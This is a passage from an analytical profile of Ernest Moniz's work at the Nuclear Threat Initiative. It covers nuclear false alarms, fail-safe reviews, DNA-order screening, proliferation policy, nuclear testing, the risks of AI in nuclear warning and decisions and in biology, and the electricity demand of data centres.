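Early in his time at NTI, Moniz gave a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued that a reliable nuclear deterrent was necessary but no longer sufficient, because new technology, cyberattacks, terrorism and tension between states had made a mistake more likely. "The risks of miscalculation should be at the forefront of our thinking," NTI quotes him as saying.

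The danger comes from how little time a president would have. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine launches it from nearby. Both countries keep missiles ready to fire before incoming warheads could destroy them. In the 2019 Axios interview *Ernest Moniz*, Moniz described a cyberattack on command systems that produces a false warning of an attack. The attacker might not be a state. With American and Russian officials barely in contact, the president would have minutes to decide and little means of checking whether the warning was real. Moniz said the risk of nuclear use was higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

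He and Nunn developed the argument that year in "The Return of Doomsday", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that the two countries were losing the treaties and regular contacts that had helped them survive the Cold War, just as cyberweapons were making warnings harder to trust. They wanted both governments to extend New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, resume talks between their militaries, and repeat Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty in 2021, and the five original nuclear powers made the declaration in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

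Nobody can measure this kind of risk, so the comparison with 1962 is a judgement, supported by a record of false alarms. Moniz told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2024) that incorrect reports of incoming strikes had reached both American and Russian presidents. In the clearest case, in 1995, Russian officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase in response to a Norwegian research rocket. In the best-known American cases, in 1979 and 1980, officers found the error before anyone woke Jimmy Carter. These episodes show that warning systems fail, but people caught the failures in time. Moniz worries more about a cyberattack because an intruder could try to make several sources of information fail at once.

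By 2024 Moniz saw deliberate use of nuclear weapons as a serious possibility again because of Putin's threats over Ukraine. Twenty years earlier, he told Physics Today, he would have called accidental use the main risk. He was also worried about China, which American intelligence expected to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, and Moniz pointed out that equal limits don't work for three countries. Some American hawks want as many weapons as Russia and China combined. If all three countries demanded as many as the other two combined, there would be an arms race unless none of them had any weapons. Moniz thinks the United States could deter both rivals with fewer than 1,550, though he hasn't offered a formula to replace equality.

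### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear forces and warning systems for ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. Reviewers might ask whether a faulty sensor could give a convincing false warning of an attack, whether an intruder could forge or block an order, and whether one insider could bypass the locks on a weapon. They recommend independent checks wherever a single failure could lead to nuclear use.

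The United States had done this systematically only once, under George H. W. Bush in the early 1990s, when hackers were not yet much of a concern. Moniz and Nunn took the idea directly to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The two chairmen wrote a review into the defence authorisation act for 2022, and the government carried it out between 2022 and 2024. This is probably the clearest case of Moniz changing government policy while at NTI.

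NTI then tried to persuade other nuclear powers. In 2025 it held workshops with Indian and Pakistani experts, and in October Moniz, Nunn and NTI's former president Joan Rohlfing led a delegation to Beijing. NTI says that senior Chinese officials were positive and that an arms control document China issued in November reflects its progress. The document mentions preventing unauthorised or accidental launches but does not order a review.

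The value of these reviews is hard to judge because a government can't publish a list of weaknesses in its command system. A review can make false warnings rarer without giving the president more time to respond to one. Reviews also do little to prevent the deliberate use of nuclear weapons, a risk Moniz now takes more seriously than he used to.

### Biosecurity and DNA orders

Biology became NTI's largest single programme under Moniz. It cost $4.8 million of the $23.2 million NTI spent in 2025, although the two main nuclear programmes together cost $6.8 million. In October 2019 NTI and Johns Hopkins University published an index of countries' readiness for epidemics. It ranked the United States first, but the Covid-19 pandemic began months later and killed Americans at one of the highest rates in the rich world.

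NTI's work on synthetic DNA is more practical. Laboratories order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and someone could order the genes of a dangerous virus this way. To prevent that, companies can screen both the sequence and the customer. NTI helped to develop the Common Mechanism, free software for screening sequences. It looks for patterns typical of harmful genes, then searches for the closest natural match to see whether the sequence comes from a controlled organism. Finally, it clears matches to ordinary genes that harmless organisms share. A person investigates anything still flagged.

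In 2024 this work moved to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a new body that NTI had set up in Geneva. IBBIS maintains the software and works on international screening standards. Because the software is free, small firms can't cite its cost as a reason not to screen, but a buyer refused by one company can still go to another that doesn't check. In 2025 American and Chinese experts convened by NTI called for governments to make screening mandatory.

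In 2024, NTI also worked with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccines, to create a compact that commits research funders to assess a project's risks before they support it.

### The 2025 task force on proliferation

In 1964, after China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric whether the United States should try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even to its friends, and the committee said yes. Sixty years later, Moniz took up the question again with Meghan O'Sullivan of Harvard's Belfer Center and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their task force of thirteen former officials and scholars from both parties unanimously gave the same answer in the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025).

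Judging from current trends, the members thought it plausible that three to five more states would seek nuclear weapons within ten years. Dozens of states have explored the option, but only nine have the bomb, and only North Korea has joined them in the past twenty-five years. The task force thought fears of a rapid cascade were probably overstated. But apart from Iran, the most likely candidates were now American allies and partners. Leaders in Poland, Germany, South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had talked openly about nuclear weapons or other arrangements for their security.

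Some American analysts would welcome allies getting their own nuclear weapons, because allies that could deter Russia or China themselves would need less American protection. The task force rejected this because an ally's government can change, its weapons could draw the United States into a nuclear war, and one exception would make it harder to refuse the next country. An attempt to build the weapons could also provoke an attack before they were ready.

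Its main recommendation was a new bargain with allies, who would build stronger conventional forces and integrate them with American ones. American officials would reassure them in public and warn them in private about the consequences of acquiring nuclear weapons. The members saw no current need to station American nuclear weapons in South Korea. They also proposed that the five original nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them, and that the United States export more reactors and offer buyers alternatives to making their own fuel.

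Moniz and O'Sullivan defended the report in PBS's *How the U.S. Can Prevent Nuclear Chaos* (2025). The interviewer, Walter Isaacson, asked how Moniz could tell South Koreans "with a straight face" that they were not safer with a bomb. Moniz replied that North Korean artillery could destroy much of Seoul without nuclear weapons, so South Korea needed better conventional defences within the alliance. His answer shows that a bomb would not protect South Koreans from every threat, but it gives them no reason to trust an American promise. The task force was franker about this, conceding that military planning cannot cover up deep doubts about American reliability.

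He also urged Trump to accept Putin's offer to observe New START's limits for another year, and to use it to start wider talks. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### Nuclear testing

The task force wanted the United States to keep its moratorium on explosive nuclear tests. A month after its report came out, Trump announced that the country would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. ExchangeMonitor's *Former EnergySec and NTI head says “ambiguity” in nuclear testing* (2025) reports Moniz's response. He thought Trump might have meant missiles, which the United States has always tested. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would involve no nuclear explosion, but Trump then seemed to contradict Wright. Moniz objected to the confusion because unclear signals about nuclear weapons invite miscalculation.

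If Trump did mean explosions, Moniz expected that other countries would abandon their own restraint and that India and Pakistan would probably start testing again. Those two would gain more from testing than the United States would, he said. They have carried out only a handful of tests each, while the United States can rely on stockpile stewardship.

The best argument for American nuclear tests is that Russia and China may already be cheating with explosions too small to detect. Moniz called the intelligence on this ambiguous and hoped this suspicion wasn't Trump's motive. Even if it is right, full-scale American tests would give both countries an excuse for much larger tests of their own.

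NTI had begun to organise against nuclear testing in 2024, when former Trump officials first proposed it. It concentrated on Nevada, the only state with a site ready for underground tests, and recruited casino owners, the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce, veterans and people harmed by earlier tests. In 2025 the state legislature unanimously asked the federal government to keep the moratorium. The resolution isn't binding, but it may carry political weight because Nevada is a swing state.

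### The handover

Moniz and Rohlfing both arranged to leave in 2025. NTI credits them with extending its work to emerging technology, building up the biosecurity programme and starting the partnership on nuclear energy. They also put more effort into reaching Congress and the public. Members of Congress had told NTI that voters rarely wrote to them about nuclear weapons, so before the 2024 Academy Awards it used the film *Oppenheimer* to draw attention to the issue and put up a thousand posters in Los Angeles. Rohlfing left in June 2025, and Wormuth succeeded Moniz that November.

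He was then one of three co-chairs of the board, with Nunn and Turner. Turner has since died, and NTI says the board has elected Ray Rothrock, a venture investor and NTI donor, to succeed Nunn as chair. The election probably came after July 2026, because Rothrock was still an ordinary director in that month's list, where Moniz appears as "Co-Chair and CEO Emeritus". Since the board now has a single chair, "emeritus" most likely applies to both titles, which would make Moniz a board member with no leadership post.

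## How did AI enter his agenda, and what does he say about it?

AI entered Moniz's work mainly through NTI, which was holding seminars on it by 2019. NTI's staff and fellows wrote nearly everything it published on the subject. Moniz himself has said little about AI, and most of his remarks came in interviews about nuclear weapons or energy. He worries that AI could mislead a leader who has minutes to respond to a nuclear warning. He also sees it as a way to detect secret weapons programmes, and he expects its data centres to need a lot of gas and nuclear power. He has no known public position on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) or on how governments should regulate AI developers.

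### What NTI did while he led it

On 8 May 2019 Dimitri Kusnezov, DOE's deputy under secretary for AI and technology, spoke at an NTI seminar about deep learning, big data and privacy. He had earlier run the supercomputing programme for stockpile stewardship. In deep learning, engineers train a program on many examples instead of writing out its rules. The program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its answers fit the examples.

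By the end of that year Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, and Nina Miller, an NTI intern, had begun a paper on AI in nuclear-weapon systems. When they finished it in 2021, NTI summarised their view of AI's effect as "neither all good nor all bad", depending on the particular use and on relations between the nuclear powers. They thought some use was inevitable and wanted governments to start managing it early. They noted that nuclear forces seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than other parts of the military, or perhaps more secretly. In July 2021 the Senate confirmed Hruby as DOE's under secretary for nuclear security, which put her in charge of the warhead programme.

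Moniz took a more visible part when he hosted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at the first NTI Innovation Forum, between late 2023 and mid-2024. An account of the conversation by Patricia Jaworek, an NTI programme officer, gives Schmidt's opinions but none of Moniz's. Schmidt was not very worried about AI in existing nuclear systems because, he said, they still relied on floppy disks, which are hard to hack. (The US Air Force had replaced the best-known ones in 2019.) He expected modernisation to remove that protection. He wanted people to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons, but warned that shrinking decision times put "meaningful human control at risk". He also suggested a "no-surprise" treaty, under which countries would not test AI systems in secret, because a rival that detected a secret test might react.

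NTI then set up FutureSafe, a programme on AI and other new technologies. Its first report, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, came out in November 2025, the month Moniz stepped down as chief executive. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) thank him for his leadership as a co-chair of the board, but he is not one of the authors. They interviewed 32 specialists and described the range of their answers without seeking a consensus, so the report is poor evidence of what Moniz thinks.

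It began with a worry among NTI's scientific advisers that keeping a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient", because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on. The report adds that an attacker could also target the people who look after nuclear weapons. A smartphone can exchange up to 200 pieces of data with a phone mast, and brokers sell some of this information. An attacker could use AI to work out these people's daily routines, then send each of them a tailored threat or lie through a private account that their employer doesn't monitor.

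The interviewees also saw benefits, including more reliable warning of attack and better ways to verify arms control agreements. Shaw and colleagues recommended that Congress create a commission on innovation in nuclear security and find new ways to involve technology companies. Interviews can show which dangers specialists take seriously, but not how likely those dangers are.

### Is a human in the loop really in control?

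Moniz set out his own concern in a February 2025 interview with Damien McElroy of *The National*, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. EFI Foundation's *Moniz speaks with The National on AI's Potential Use* describes the subject as AI in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Moniz's argument begins with the lack of time. In Lynn Thoman's podcast interview *Former Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz*, he estimated that once a missile from Russia had been identified, the president would have only about ten minutes of its half-hour flight left to decide.

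Nobody can go through raw satellite and radar data in ten minutes, so a leader depends on a briefing. Moniz expects AI to prepare that briefing, and nobody can see how such a system reached its conclusions. The leader would still give the order but could not judge the information behind it, so having a human in the loop may not provide real control.

The claim that nobody can see how AI reaches its conclusions needs some qualification. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that everything an advanced system has learned is contained in a vast set of numbers, which people generally can't turn into rules they understand. But a president can't directly observe a general's reasoning either, and engineers could require an AI system to list the radar tracks and satellite images behind each conclusion, so that officers could check the evidence even if they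 couldn't follow the calculation.

Checking takes time, though, and the officers would need evidence from outside the system. Lin illustrates this with the false alarm of November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI system that combined those data would almost certainly have reported one. To recognise the error, someone had to look beyond the sensor data. Moniz's argument is therefore strongest where every report that reaches the leader has passed through the same system.

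In November 2024, three months before Moniz's interview, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was valuable because China had said little publicly on the question. But it covers only the decision itself, so a government could automate everything from the satellites to the final recommendation and still comply, as long as its president gave the order.

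Lin makes the same criticism of promises to keep a human in the loop. He adds that people tend to defer too readily to computers, known as automation bias. The American policy he quotes is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, since it requires a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the president's decision as well as for carrying it out. That seems to cover part of what worries Moniz, but Lin notes that it is unclear whether such commitments extend to assessing early-warning data.

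Lin also argues that many uses of AI in nuclear forces carry little risk. He favours uses where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the results, and engineers can measure performance and isolate a failure. Predicting which missile parts will soon need replacement is one example. AI might also strengthen human control by helping to keep unauthorised people away from weapons. This is consistent with Moniz's argument, which concerns warnings and decisions made in minutes. Warning of a nuclear attack fails most of Lin's tests because an error could be catastrophic, there is hardly any time for review, and engineers have no data from a real missile attack to measure performance against.

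Moniz's own example of a good use passes them easily. He told Thoman that NTI had used machine learning several years earlier to search large amounts of data for signs of nuclear proliferation. In one country, it found five or six previously unidentified organisations with very suspicious trade patterns. Analysts can spend months checking a lead like that, and a false one wastes their time but doesn't risk a war.

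AI could also give a president more of the thirty minutes to decide, by helping officers identify a missile or resolve conflicting signals faster. Lin accepts that possibility, but also accepts that AI could produce more false indications of attack. More recently, Slovic and Lin (2026) warned in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Faster analysis helps only if governments use the minutes it saves for checking, and rivals that also have faster systems would press them to act sooner.

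Governments could reduce the time pressure without changing anything about AI. Lin points out that a country without missiles in fixed silos would not have to launch before an attack arrived, although he doesn't say whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles. A false report from AI or a faulty radar would then be less dangerous.

An arms control agreement on AI would be much harder to verify than the one Moniz negotiated with Iran. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure enriched uranium, and satellites can watch missile silos. Lin explains that to find out what a computer does, inspectors would have to see the code it is actually running, and a government could easily disguise that code's purpose. Lin concludes that states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements of this kind, and he puts more hope in limits that each country sets for itself.

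In September 2026, after Moniz had left, NTI published *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. In it, Isabelle Williams, who co-wrote FutureSafe, argues that the debate about AI in nuclear weapons systems focuses too narrowly on launch decisions. AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which can affect how a leader understands a crisis. Williams calls on every nuclear-armed state to examine these uses in the fail-safe reviews that Moniz and Nunn had promoted. She doubts that reviewers can still assume equipment will behave largely as its designers intended, or that tests will reveal its faults.

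Such a review would let officials check for the problem Moniz raises. They could trace each report that reaches the president and make sure that at least one arrives without passing through the same AI system as the others. But the last American review took about two years, and companies release new AI models every few months, so reviewers would have to repeat at least the part on AI much more often. They would also need expertise that few people have. Williams notes that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

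### Biology: what NTI asked for and what Moniz signed

NTI uses the label AIxBio for AI capabilities that help people engineer living systems. In 2024 it brought together more than 25 biosecurity specialists, AI experts and policymakers for the first meeting of what became the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Tianjin University, among others. One of the forum's working groups studies biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Another monitors new capabilities and works on ways to assess their risks.

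In 2025 experts associated with the forum published a warning, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. They expect AI to help unskilled people make dangerous pathogens by giving them knowledge and solving laboratory problems. They also expect it to help skilled attackers design pathogens worse than any in nature, possibly within a few years if developers and governments don't add safeguards.

The signatories also fear that AI could weaken existing defences, including the screening of DNA orders. A design tool can change much of a gene's sequence while preserving what its protein does, and screening software may no longer recognise the altered version. Wittmann and colleagues, in a team led by Microsoft researchers, showed this in *Science* in October 2025 with computer-designed variants of toxins and other harmful proteins. After software updates, the screening tools caught most of the variants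 they had missed, but not all.

The statement calls on governments, companies, universities, charities and civil society to develop rules and technical safeguards together. It doesn't specify when a company should withhold a model or who should enforce the rules, and NTI published its recommended actions separately. The general wording probably helped attract signatories as different as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand.

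Moniz did not sign the statement. Its 43 signatories include two NTI staff members, Jaime Yassif and Hayley Severance. His absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since most signatories specialise in biology, biosecurity or AI, and he was running NTI, which published the statement. But its predictions can't be attributed to him. The same is true of NTI's advice to the Trump administration in 2025, when its biosecurity programme asked for AIxBio safeguards to be a priority in the national AI plan.

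The most direct test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology came in February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

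This counts against the claim that chatbots had already made such work easy for beginners by mid-2025, but it doesn't show that they gave no help. Just nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that measure. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain those results too.

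The trial also can't show what later models can do. Only a new trial could show whether a better model would help beginners past the steps where most of them failed, or make little difference because the problem was handling cells and equipment. NTI reported in spring 2026 that protein design tools had continued to improve and that AI coding agents had made computational biology easier. The trial tested beginners, so it doesn't address the fear that AI could help experts design something worse than a natural pathogen.

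### Power for data centres

Moniz has spoken more concretely about AI's use of electricity. At the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston in March 2024, he said that utilities were struggling to work out how to supply the new data centres and would have to rely more on gas, coal and nuclear plants. "We're not going to build 100 gigawatts of new renewables in a few years," he said, according to The Wall Street Journal (2024).

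That was too pessimistic about construction. According to the US Energy Information Administration, developers added about 35 gigawatts of large solar and wind plants in 2024 and about as much in 2025, and they planned more for 2026. But a solar farm produces on average only about a quarter of its full capacity, while data centres need power around the clock.

Moniz made that point to Thoman with an analysis of Texas, which has more wind power than any other state. He said the state had ninety days with essentially no wind in 2019, nine of them in a row, and that gas plants made up the difference. He must have meant very little wind, since Texas turbines produce some electricity every day. But he is still right that batteries lasting a few hours can't cover a calm week, so someone has to pay for backup plants or for long power lines to windier places.

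He also told Thoman that data centres accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the growth in electricity demand at various utilities, and would probably use about 9 per cent of American electricity by 2030. He noted that data centres also support commerce and finance, so not all of that electricity is for AI. His figure was at the top of the range that the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, had published in 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated a share of 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028, so 9 per cent looks reasonable.

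The United States used about 4,100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. If that grew by 3 per cent a year, the rate Moniz cited, 9 per cent of the 2030 total would be about 440 terawatt-hours. Generating that much would take more than fifty large reactors, over half the current American fleet.

Moniz thinks technology companies can help to pay for new power plants. In July 2024, at the Aspen Security Forum panel *From Co to EVs*, he said that companies such as Google and Microsoft were pushing to pool their demand for clean power. If they ordered together, suppliers would have enough work to justify new factories. He also wanted governments to share the financial risk with private investors. The same reasoning underlies the bulk orders that NTI and the EFI Foundation promote, but here the customers would be data-centre owners.

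The companies can afford to pay more for reliable clean power than an ordinary utility can, so their demand may be the best chance in decades to get several copies of one reactor design built. Those reactors won't help much by 2030, because a large reactor takes many years to license and build. In the meantime, gas will probably supply much of the growth, as Moniz predicted.

Moniz has financial ties to companies that could benefit. He told the Aspen audience that he was on the board of a fusion company and so was "not completely neutral" about that technology. He had also joined the board of Southern Company, a utility company that gains when electricity demand rises. Its subsidiary Georgia Power led the construction of the two new reactors in Georgia.

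AI has become a regular but secondary topic in his interviews. In April 2026 The DSR Network's *AI, Energy and Climate Podcast* released a conversation in which David Sandalow of Columbia University asked him about the war in Iran and AI's effects on nuclear security and energy innovation. EFI Foundation's *Moniz on DSR Network's AI, Energy, and Climate Podcast* quotes one remark from it, about creating markets for technologies such as hydrogen and autonomous vehicles. In the EFI Foundation's podcast that November, AI in energy and security took up less than three minutes.

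His EFI Foundation is now looking at AI as a tool for energy research as well as a source of energy demand. *AI for DOE, DOE for AI with Adria Wilson* (2026) proposes that DOE use AI at every stage between a discovery and a product on the market. DOE's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, largely stops at the discovery. Moniz had tried to close the same gap between discovery and market when he reorganised DOE in 2013.
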